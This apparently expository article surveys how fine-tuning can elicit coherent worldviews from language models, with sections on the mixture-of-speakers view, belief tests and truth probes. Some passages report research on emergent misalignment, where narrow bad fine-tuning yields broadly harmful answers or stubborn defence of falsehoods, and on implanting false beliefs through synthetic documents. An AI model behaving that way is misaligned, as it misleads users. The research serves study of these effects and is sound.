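# Eliciting distinct world models from language models by fine-tuning

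## In what sense does a language model hold several world models?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on documents by millions of authors who disagreed with one another. These include works of Ptolemaic and modern astronomy, medical advice from 1890 and from last year, and conspiracy theories and their refutations. To predict all of these documents well, the network must be able to continue each one consistently with the beliefs it expresses.

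Eliciting a distinct world model means using further training to bring out one of these pictures of the world as a connected whole. If it works, a model trained on a few outdated facts should also give outdated answers, consistent with one another, on subjects the training examples didn't cover. Otherwise, the training has changed little beyond vocabulary and manner. Most experiments on the question date from 2025 and 2026, and most of them started from chat models, which had already been trained to favour a single voice.

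### Base models, chat models and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Formally, it is a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$, which gives the probability of every possible next token given the tokens so far. To generate text, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by gradient descent. This algorithm computes which small change to each weight would have made the actual next token more probable, makes that change, and repeats this on more text.

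A base model has had only this training. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) likens it to a very powerful auto-complete. If it receives a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. To make a chat model, developers train the base model further on dialogues and reward the answers they prefer, until it responds as one helpful assistant.

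Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Many experimenters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a less resource-intensive form that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If a layer's weights form a matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, while at rank 16 $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072, which is less than one per cent of that. This small addition can still have wide effects because every input to the layer passes through it.

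### Three meanings of "world model"

The term "world model" has no agreed definition (Melanie Mitchell, 2025, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*), and people who argue about it often mean different things.

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a simulator of an environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, divided an agent into a large network that learns a compressed representation of the environment and a small controller that learns to act using that network. The survey *World Models* (2026) also uses the term for a model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on the agent's actions.

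Researchers who study the insides of networks usually mean a hidden state structure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this sense a precise form. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the observation that reaches the network, $f(\alpha(w))$ the activations that the network computes from it, and $\varphi(w)$ some simplified description of the world, such as the position of the pieces on a board. The network contains a world model if a simple function $g$, typically a linear one, recovers the description from the activations:

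$$\varphi(w) = g(f(\alpha(w)))$$

To count as learned, the description must also be one that no equally simple function could compute from the raw input. If such a function exists, the description was already in the data. Accuracy is not part of the definition, so Li and colleagues would not say that a program had a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicted every position from a look-up table.

The third meaning is a worldview, the connected set of claims and regularities from which one could derive a model's answers about the world. In the worldview of an English speaker of the 1890s, Victoria reigns, ether fills space and nobody has flown an aeroplane, so the fastest way to New York is by steamship. Experiments on eliciting world models are about worldviews, and "world model" means a worldview below except where a study concerns a hidden state structure.

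World models differ in how much can be derived from them. Mitchell describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table returns memorised answers. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also gives their positions tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A language model that repeats sentences from Victorian newspapers has at least a look-up table. The more interesting claim is that fine-tuning could bring out a world model further up the scale.

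### The mixture view

Suppose that every text comes from some speaker $z$, who has beliefs and a manner of writing. The probability of a text is then a weighted sum over speakers:

$$p(\text{text}) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(\text{text} \mid z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is how common a speaker is in the training collection, and $p(\text{text} \mid z)$ is how likely that speaker is to produce this text. Any distribution can be written in this form, so the equation alone implies nothing about the network. The mixture view is the stronger claim that something inside the network plays the role of $z$, and that changing it changes the model's answers on many subjects together.

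Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the claim on an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and contains ten propositions. Andreas trained a small recurrent network from scratch on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

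So the toy network had a readable and adjustable counterpart of $z$. Andreas concludes more generally that a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs has, as a whole, no belief about a disputed proposition, and that only the speakers it models in a given context have one. He acknowledges that real models are messier. His opening example is a passage from text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, which has no single coherent author behind it because the narrator never ate grilled cheese before the mother's death, yet the mother always made it for the narrator as a child.

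Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, restate the view for dialogue with full-sized models. Writing $u$ for the next utterance, $c$ for the conversation so far and $z$ for the speaker's unobserved state (emotions, beliefs, goals), they describe human conversation as

$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz$$

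Next-token training pulls a model's distribution toward that of its training text, so a base model should inherit the mixture. Assistant training then changes the factor $p(z \mid c)$. The personality part of $z$ becomes largely independent of $c$, so the model replies in the same voice whatever the conversation suggests about who is speaking. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their chat versions on five collections of dialogue. The base models assigned about the same probability to human replies as to their own samples, while the chat versions assigned very high probability to their own outputs and much lower probability to human replies. This is good evidence that chat training moves a model away from the range of human speakers. It is weaker evidence for a $z$ inside the base model, since any well-calibrated predictor would assign similar probabilities to human replies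 and its own samples.

### What a prompt changes, and what fine-tuning changes

A prompt does not change the model's parameters. On the mixture view, it provides evidence about the speaker in one context, and the model continues the text according to the posterior $p(z \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(z)\, p(\text{prompt} \mid z)$. The next conversation starts again from the prior $p(z)$. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proves a version of this for an idealised model that fits its training distribution exactly.

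Actual models can fall well short of the ideal. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a model must infer a traveller's preferences over five rounds of flight choices. Without training on the task, Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Fine-tuning on the correct answers raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%.

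Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so perhaps $p(z)$ in every context at once. A small calculation shows why a few examples might then go a long way. Let there be two speakers, one from the 1890s with prior probability 0.02 and a modern one with 0.98, so that the odds are 1 to 49. Let every training answer be 20 times likelier from the 1890s speaker. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20 for each answer:

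| Training answers | Odds, 1890s to modern | Probability of the 1890s speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 20 to 49 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 400 to 49 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8,000 to 49 | 0.99 |

Three answers about one subject would thus make the model likely to answer as the 1890s speaker on every subject. This pattern made the old-bird-names experiment striking. After fine-tuning on outdated names for birds, chat models gave nineteenth-century answers to questions that had nothing to do with birds. Even with a prior of 0.0001, which may be more realistic for a chat model, the probability of the 1890s speaker is 0.44 after three answers and 0.94 after four.

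The calculation leaves out other speakers who would have given the same answers. A modern novelist who imitates Victorian prose, for example, could also have a prior of 0.02 and be 20 times likelier than the ordinary modern speaker to produce each answer. After three answers, the Victorian and the novelist would each have a probability of about 0.50. More answers of the same kind would not separate them, because they differ in their beliefs about the world and the training data contain no evidence about those beliefs.

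*Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior* (Jozdien, 2022), a LessWrong post, applied this reasoning to text-davinci-002 before the recent experiments. When asked whether bugs are real, that model tended to equivocate with high confidence, whereas the older base model davinci did not. Jozdien proposed that the model had treated the polite, neutral fine-tuning text as evidence that it should simulate worlds where such text is far more common than in ours. Because this text carried heavy weight in training, the model's "world prior" had narrowed as well as shifted. That would explain why the model drifted back to a wholesome wedding toast after someone inserted an accusation of murder. Jozdien treats the simulated world as the variable, whereas Andreas and Kang treat the speaker as the variable. The post offers no experiment that would distinguish a change in the simulated world from a change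 in the model's manners, and Jozdien allows that the idea may explain too much.

### Why gradient descent need not follow Bayes' rule

Imagine a network that stored $p(z)$ openly, as one adjustable score $s_z$ per speaker, with a softmax (exponentiate, then normalise) turning scores into probabilities. Differentiating the log-probability of a training answer gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p(\text{text})}{\partial s_z} = p(z \mid \text{text}) - p(z)$$

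which is the Bayesian posterior minus the prior. Each step therefore points in the Bayesian direction. Its size is another matter. For the first answer in the example the gradient is 0.27 for the 1890s score and −0.27 for the modern one. Bayes' rule adds ln 20, about 3.0, to the log-odds. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.054, and the probability creeps from 0.02 to 0.021. Repeat the same answer a thousand times, however, and the probability approaches 1, although a Bayesian would count that answer once.

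Real networks don't store such a list of scores, and fine-tuning can lower the loss in more than one way. It may raise the weight of the 1890s speaker. It may instead change $p(\text{text} \mid z)$ for the modern speaker, so that this speaker uses old bird names but is otherwise the same, or it may add a rule that applies only to questions about birds. All three changes fit the training answers. Which one results depends on the learner's inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn when limited data fit several.

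Some evidence suggests that bias is roughly Bayesian. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the functions that gradient descent finds in standard deep networks with the Bayesian posterior over functions that fit the same data, and the two agreed closely, with second-order differences. But those networks were not pretrained language models. The posterior was also over functions, and a narrow rule about birds is a function too, so even a perfectly Bayesian learner would learn that rule if the rule had a higher prior than a complete change of speaker.

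Comparisons in language models give more direct grounds for doubting that prompting and fine-tuning perform the same update on the same evidence. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Although fine-tuning supported some reversed relations when they were part of a larger structure of knowledge, the prompt led to more flexible generalisation overall.

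The format of the fine-tuning data also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Human-written documents did not reliably cause it, but synthetic question-and-answer pairs derived from the same content did. A defender of the mixture view can reasonably reply that a document the model reads is weaker evidence about the assistant than an answer given in the assistant's place. But this means that content alone does not determine the update.

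Fine-tuning might also damage the speakers themselves, whereas the Bayesian calculation changes only their weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also degrades a model's general capacity to simulate characters and keep them distinct.

### Truthful and untruthful speakers

An earlier set of experiments tested whether speakers in a language model form groups that share beliefs across subjects. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain why models seemed to separate true statements from false ones although nobody had labelled their training text. They hypothesized that truthful sources resemble one another, in style or in the facts they accept, and so form a cluster, a truthful persona. (A persona is the character, with its own beliefs and manner, that a model's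 text is consistent with.) A model could infer the cluster from context and answer accordingly.

One experiment used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from a question alone whether the model's answer would be true. The model was Alpaca, which is instruction-tuned, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, which is above chance but far from reliable.

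Next they fine-tuned Alpaca with LoRA on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on the others, which shared no facts with the training set. An automatic judge rated 39% of answers truthful before training and 74% after. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary question sets of the same size gave no improvement, so practice at answering questions cannot account for the rise. The results don't fully rule out a simpler explanation, that the model learned to say "no" more often, which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition. On a separate set of misconceptions, human raters judged 54% of answers truthful before training and 59% after training on true answers, a difference within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 31%.

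The synthetic experiment suggests a possible source of such transfer. Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on equations, each preceded by the name of the agent that produced it. Every operator had a true and a false interpretation. In one version of the data, one group of agents nearly always used the true interpretation and another group almost never did. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no truthful group. They then tested agents on an operator that the model had never seen them use. When the data contained a truthful group, the model extended truthful agents' truthfulness and untruthful agents' errors to the new operator. Without such a group, there was no clear pattern, and the model gave false answers for the most truthful test agent because the training agent most similar to it was wrong about that operator.

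Probes on the version with groups also recovered both the true and the false answer, whichever agent's name was in the equation. The network had apparently computed both and then selected one. If so, fine-tuning would need to change only which answer it selects. These models had four layers and the speaker's name was given in the input, so it is unknown how far this mechanism carries over to large models. The dependence on the data is more useful for historical worldviews, because evidence about one subject can affect a model's answers on others if the training text contains speakers whose beliefs on those subjects go together, as they presumably do in books from one decade.

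### Fragments and local rules

On a rival view, a network holds many local rules that each work in some situations and may contradict one another, so there is no complete component to bring out. Quanta Magazine (2025), in *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, reports an example from researchers at Harvard and MIT. A language model gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets. It could have found detours if it had encoded a consistent street map. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) likewise attributes language models' arithmetic to a bag of heuristics, with single neurons that respond to particular ranges or digit patterns in the result.

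The best-known dispute concerns OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that linear probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations with 99.5% accuracy, and that editing this encoded state changed the moves it predicted. By most standards, that is a hidden state structure. A group of student researchers later found that the network seemed to compute the board from many local rules, such as one that updates three particular squares when a certain move has just been played and two of those squares are occupied. Both findings can be true, because a network can use an accurate representation of the board that it computes from many separate rules.

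By analogy, a language model's picture of the 1890s might consist of period spelling, some period medicine and some old species names, with little to connect them. The evidence for the rival view comes from board games, street grids and arithmetic, so extending it to worldviews is a guess. A model need only be as coherent as its period sources, because real Victorians contradicted themselves, and Mitchell thinks that people, too, probably mix abstract models with heuristics.

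### What each view predicts for fine-tuning

If fine-tuning mainly reweights speakers, a few examples should be enough to change the model's behavior, provided that they clearly indicate one speaker. The change should extend to subjects unrelated to the examples as well as related ones. Most of it should disappear if the framing gives another reason for the examples, such as a lesson on the history of ornithology. Fine-tuning should not produce a speaker with no basis in the pretraining text.

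If the model holds fragments, the change should be weaker on questions less similar to the training examples. Training on old bird names might also make the model's zoology old-fashioned but not its medicine. Subjects would shift at different rates, and the model would often fail questions that require combining two period beliefs, even when it gives each belief correctly by itself.

Incoherent answers would be weaker evidence against the mixture view than one might hope. The persona selection model is a recent account in which training selects among characters learned in pretraining. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that this account does not predict how coherent the selected character will be.

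Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a related pair of accounts of broad misalignment on one chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On the inference account, the model treats bad training answers as evidence about their author and revises a representation of that author that it uses everywhere. On the accumulation account, optimising the model for the narrow task happens to change its other behaviour too. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the speaker described as careful. The differences in its activations pointed in similar directions across four unrelated domains. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Spreading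 a fixed amount of bad data over four domains increased the misalignment, as the inference account predicts.

Other results in the paper fit that account less well. Blocking the directions also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so the broader effect may have disappeared simply because the model had learned nothing. At the first training step, harmless chat data pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. Recklessness is also a trait of character, and two speakers can differ in it completely while agreeing on every fact about the world.

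## How can a coherent world model be told from a change of style?

A test for a new world model needs questions whose correct answers differ between the old world and the new one, whatever the tone of the reply. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a chat model on the claim that light travels through an aether, the invisible medium most nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all space. The resulting model might be coherent, giving answers that all follow from a world with an aether. It might instead be an imitator that produces sentences about the aether but otherwise answers from modern physics.

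Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, made the early case for deciding such matters by logical consistency. They treated belief as a matter of degree. A model has more of it if its answers survive paraphrase, agree with what the belief entails, and leave logically unrelated answers alone. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, added resistance to challenge and the model's internal representation of the claim. "Belief" in this literature is shorthand for a state that helps to predict a model's answers. For the aether, these criteria give five tests. The first four look for the new belief, and the last checks for unwanted changes elsewhere:

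| Test | Question or statement | Coherent believer | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What carries light from the Sun to the Earth? | The aether | The aether |
| Inferential steps | Two light beams travel out and back over equal distances, one along the Earth's motion and one across it. Do they return together? | No, the beam along the motion returns slightly later | Yes, light has the same speed in every direction |
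| Challenge | Are you sure? Physicists say that light needs no medium. | Yes, a wave must be a wave in something | I was mistaken, light needs no medium |
| Internal representation | "Light waves travel through an aether" | Activations resemble those for true statements | Activations resemble those for false statements |
| Unchanged knowledge | How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth? | About eight minutes | About eight minutes, perhaps with a needless remark about the aether |

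### Direct questions

A correct answer to a direct question shows that training changed the model's output on the subject, but a model that only imitates could give that answer from a memorised sentence. Rephrasing the question makes this harder. Hase and colleagues measured how often models gave the same answer to two phrasings of a question, and found a rate of 69.5% on one set of questions and 25.8% on another. Their models were small and old (about 100 million parameters, fine-tuned for question answering), so these figures don't show how consistent current systems are.

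A finer version uses the model's probabilities instead of a sampled reply. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a measure called P(True), in which the prompt presents a statement and offers two options, A (correct) and B (incorrect). If the model assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This can reveal a partial shift that a single reply would hide. But it is still self-report, and the training that made the imitator talk about the aether may also make it choose A.

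### Worldview surveys

A worldview survey is a long list of direct questions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave two surveys from human psychology to eight chat models from six developers. The Primals Inventory has eighteen items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, each scored from 0 to 5. Each model completed it ten times, one item per call and with no memory of its earlier answers. On average the models scored below the mean of 5,171 human respondents on all four scales, and the gap was largest for "alive". The other survey has 42 questions about subjects such as human nature, knowledge and free will, with 119 possible positions. On 53 of these positions, all eight models agreed every time.

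Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the Primals Inventory to the base model Llama 3.1 70B and to its chat version to find out where the difference from people arises. The base model scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive", and just below it on "enticing". The chat version scored significantly lower on the first three and no differently on "enticing". They suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm may come to represent the world as less safe and less good. They point out that comparing one pair of models can't show which part of the later training is responsible.

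Averaging across different speakers and random noise could explain at least some of the difference. The base model took the inventory twenty times because its answers varied more from one run to the next. On the mixture view, its average could combine many speakers with different outlooks, none of whom holds the average one. Random replies would average 2.5 on every scale, and the human means for "safe" and "alive" are 2.88 and 3.01, with standard deviations of about 1. A base model that often failed to follow the format could therefore score in the human range on those two scales without having any outlook.

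The chat models' answers were stable when the researchers paraphrased all eighteen items. The new scale scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, so the results don't depend on published wording that the models may have memorised. But a model playing a well-rehearsed character would also answer consistently. Giving the models one-sentence identities barely changed their Primals scores but changed many of their positions on the longer survey. "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" had the largest effect. Lopez-Sola and colleagues leave open whether the stated positions correspond to internal representations that guide behaviour elsewhere.

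### Questions some inferential steps away

The question about the two light beams never mentions an aether. To answer as a believer, the model must combine the aether with the Earth's motion through it. If light has speed $c$ relative to the aether and the Earth moves at speed $v$, the round trips over a distance $L$ take

$$t_{\text{along}} = \frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1 - v^2/c^2}, \qquad t_{\text{across}} = \frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

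If $v$ is 30 kilometres a second, the beam along the motion takes longer than the beam across it by about five billionths of the travel time. We would have no reason to expect this prediction from a model that had only memorised sentences about the aether.

Even so, some real believers would have predicted no delay, because they thought the Earth drags the nearby aether along with it. The answer to a fair question has to follow from the particular world the training data describe. Slocum and colleagues therefore write a description of several paragraphs for each false fact, working out its main consequences before they generate any training documents. One false fact is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then ask the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long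 ovens last at their working temperature.

Hase and colleagues used a stricter check. They fine-tuned small models to classify statements as true or false, using pairs in which one statement entails the other. For example, if a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain. When a model classified the first statement correctly, it was right about the second 85.6% of the time. The contrapositive should also hold, so a model that denies that a viper has a brain should deny that it is a vertebrate. The models did so in only 16.5% of such cases. A model could reach the high figure without inference, by classifying each statement correctly by itself, and the low figure suggests that this is roughly what happened. For the aether, the corresponding question is whether sunlight would reach the Earth if there were no medium between the Sun and the Earth, and a model that believes in the aether should answer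 no.

A capable imitator can pass all of these tests. Historians of physics can work out what an aether theorist would predict without believing the theory, and so can a model trained on enough of their writing. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models that were only given a persuasive system prompt also reasoned from the false fact, but often abandoned it in debate. Success on questions several steps removed from a claim shows that the model can use the claim as a premise. An inductive bias probe tests for a connected model of a domain in a different way, by fine-tuning a model on small new datasets and measuring how it extrapolates.

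### Resistance to challenge

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) placed a false claim in the model's own previous reply and followed it with a fixed challenge: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model then classified the response as defending the claim, retracting it, hedging or being incoherent. Slocum and colleagues used stronger challenges. They told the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.

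The best challenge for the aether would be the experiment of Michelson and Morley, who looked for the delay in 1887 and did not find it. A coherent believer could answer as Lorentz and FitzGerald did, who kept the aether by proposing that bodies contract along their direction of motion. This defence is better evidence of a coherent world model than repeating the claim, because it connects the claim to other parts of physics.

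A model that is merely stubborn also passes this test. Sturgeon and colleagues' emergently misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including basic geography. A model's defence rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the same model's rates for true statements and for falsehoods that training should not have affected.

Failure is also ambiguous, because chat models have a general tendency to give in to users and a character may have its own reasons to back down. The system prompt for Sturgeon and colleagues' Darwin described him as modest and prone to hedge when speculating, and their models often retracted a claim while staying in character. The real Darwin might have done the same if told that many experts disagreed.

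### Truth probes

A truth probe is a linear classifier that separates a model's activations for true statements from its activations for false ones, so it does not rely on the model's reply.

Sturgeon and colleagues started with 800 true and 800 false statements from a collection that Marks and Tegmark published in 2024. They ran the model on each statement and recorded its activations in one layer at the last token, because only there has the network processed the whole statement. In Llama 3.3 70B this gives a list $h$ of 8,192 numbers. They put these numbers on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression, which looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

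$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w \cdot h + b$$

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. A penalty on large weights limits how far the fit can rely on accidents of the sample. The number $s$ is the raw score of a statement.

A probe could achieve this by learning cues specific to one topic. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained the probe on all but one of the collection's datasets and tested it on the one left out. They measured AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one (guessing gives 0.5). The average AUC was 0.85 at layer 30 of Llama and ranged from 0.70 to 0.84 at the other layers they list between 18 and 32. When training and test statements came from the same topics, the probe classified about 96% of statements correctly. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but some of what the probe learns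 is probably specific to the topics it was trained on.

After fine-tuning, the experimenter applies the probe to the aether statement. A score near those of true statements shows that the network represents the claim much as it represents ordinary facts, even when it hasn't been asked a question. A model that only imitated the belief, without any change in how it represents physics, would fail. But in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt was often enough to make a model pass a standard probe, so this test isn't sufficient by itself either.

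### Calibration and retraining

Raw scores are hard to compare between models, since fine-tuning or a different chat format can shift the whole scale. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore calibrate them:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \frac{s - \text{mean}_{\text{false}}}{\text{mean}_{\text{true}} - \text{mean}_{\text{false}}}$$

The average false statement then has a score of 0 and the average true one a score of 1. Suppose that before fine-tuning these averages are −4 and 2, and that the aether statement has a raw score of −2.8. Its calibrated score is (−2.8 + 4) / (2 + 4) = 0.20. After fine-tuning, the averages are −5 and 3 and the statement has a raw score of −1, so its calibrated score is (−1 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.50. The calibrated lift is the difference, 0.30.

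The second measurement may need a new probe, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction in activation space that separates true from false. The old probe then measures partly along the wrong axis. Sturgeon and colleagues measured the cosine between the old and new probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was about 0.97 for Llama models fine-tuned on the replies of historical characters, so retraining the probe made little difference, but 0.58 for the emergently misaligned Llama model.

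The labels used to retrain a probe come from modern knowledge, but a model that had fully adopted another world would represent some of the "true" training statements as false. The safest training statements are those on which both worlds agree. The choice of scale also affects the result. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much false claims a character would accept rose relative to those it would reject. For one of their methods, which trains the character more deeply, the rise was 0.20 with a retrained probe, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction and recalibrated averages. All three are positive, but a roughly tenfold range for the same model suggests that the sign of the rise is more reliable than its size.

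*Social Priors* (2026) instead used one probe from the original Qwen3-32B for all fifteen models trained to hold different worlds. The researchers first checked that the probe still separated 200 other true and false statements in each trained model, and AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. They also scored negated claims. In a model that believes in the aether, "Light does not travel through an aether" should score low and the affirmative version high. This pattern would rule out a probe that merely responds to the word "aether".

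### Knowledge that should not change

Believers in the aether and modern physicists agree that sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth. If fine-tuning changes a model's answer about this, it has done something other than instil a belief in the aether. Facts closely related to the changed belief make the best test because side effects are most likely there. Hase and colleagues changed a model's answer about which award a person had received, then checked its answer about where the same person had studied. Depending on the method, 41% to 48% of these related answers stayed the same, compared with 54% to 64% of other answers.

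Slocum and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. Models trained only on documents about an implanted fact tended to mention it in reply to unrelated questions. The researchers reduced this by adding 40,000 ordinary web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents and starting each synthetic document with a marker.

A pure imitator passes this test easily, and so does a model without fine-tuning. The test is useful because it rules out some ways of passing the other four, such as training the model to accept any claim. Which facts should stay unchanged depends on the target. If the target is the whole worldview of 1882, fine-tuning should add the aether to the model's picture of the world and remove aeroplanes and DNA, leaving only facts known in both periods unchanged.

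### Matched false statements

The most important control is a set of statements that are false today and that the target worldview would also reject. Sturgeon and colleagues call these era-false, and call statements that are false today but were accepted at the time era-believed. They generated 120 of each for every historical person, on matching topics. For Darwin, "Light waves travel through an aether" is era-believed, while "Sunlight reaches the Earth instantly" is era-false because his contemporaries knew it was wrong.

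Fine-tuning might raise the scores of all false statements, perhaps because the model has seen many false sentences or because it distinguishes true from false less well. If the score of the statement about instant sunlight in the numerical example rises from 0.10 to 0.25, then half of the 0.30 rise for the aether statement has nothing to do with Victorian beliefs, and only the remaining 0.15 counts as evidence for the worldview.

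Reporting only this difference can also mislead, because it grows even when the scores of accepted falsehoods stay the same and those of rejected ones fall. This is roughly what happened when Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned models on the replies of historical characters. The models became more selective about falsehoods without scoring the aether as much closer to true, so a reader needs both scores as well as the difference.

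If a model has adopted the period's whole worldview, scores should also fall for modern truths that people of the period would have denied, such as that light can travel without a medium. It is hard to write good matching statements for these truths, and Sturgeon and colleagues did not match theirs by topic.

The input also needs a control. When Sturgeon and colleagues put biographical facts about a person in the prompt, Llama's scores for that person's era-believed statements fell less than its scores for the era-false ones. Facts about other historical people produced about three quarters of the effect, so most of it did not depend on who the person was. In the smaller Qwen model, only the person's own biography had this effect.

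### What truth probes might measure instead

The most serious objection to truth probes is that they may track how plausible a sentence is, or how well it fits with other text, and not whether the model treats it as true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that such probes may not measure "truth", and that it is unclear whether models use the information the probes detect when they answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the classification task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode. Plausibility is a particular worry here because training on Victorian prose makes Victorian sentences more probable, whether or not it changes what the model treats as true about physics.

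Researchers can test whether a truth score reflects likelihood by using a dataset of likely and unlikely continuations of text that makes no factual claims. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on that dataset in Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to true and false statements. To the extent that such probes separate true statements from false ones, the network's representations of likelihood and truth overlap, and a rise in a truth score could come from either.

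There may also be no single truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports nearly unrelated probe directions for different tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions were reliable mainly for factual recall, and that they depended on the layer and on whether the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred well among five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on those five types, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on all the domains together did produce a direction that worked across them. The aether statement is a plain factual claim, the kind on which probes do best, but a probe trained on modern facts could still behave differently on a character's beliefs.

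Comparing era-believed falsehoods with matched false statements partly addresses the plausibility objection. Before any persona training, the two kinds of falsehood had nearly the same probe scores, so the era-believed ones did not start out looking truer. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to distinguish them. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth probe, so the truth probe is apparently not just detecting what the person would say. The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and orthogonal probes can still give correlated scores if the activations vary along both directions together.

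A better reply would connect the probe to behaviour. When challenged, Sturgeon and colleagues' persona models were more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. The defence rate rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the mean score to 27% at one above, but the average correlation was only 0.21. The scores also came from layer 30 of Llama, where the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text does no better than chance on statements in chat format. They therefore chose layer 56 for their main results.

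Slocum and colleagues used adversarial probes, which look for any linear direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements, including implanted true ones. If there is no such direction, linear probing gives no evidence that the model treats the falsehoods differently. But finding one doesn't show that the model disbelieves them, because the direction may reflect the style of the synthetic documents, which in their case contained more words of surprise than ordinary text.

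### Errors by model judges

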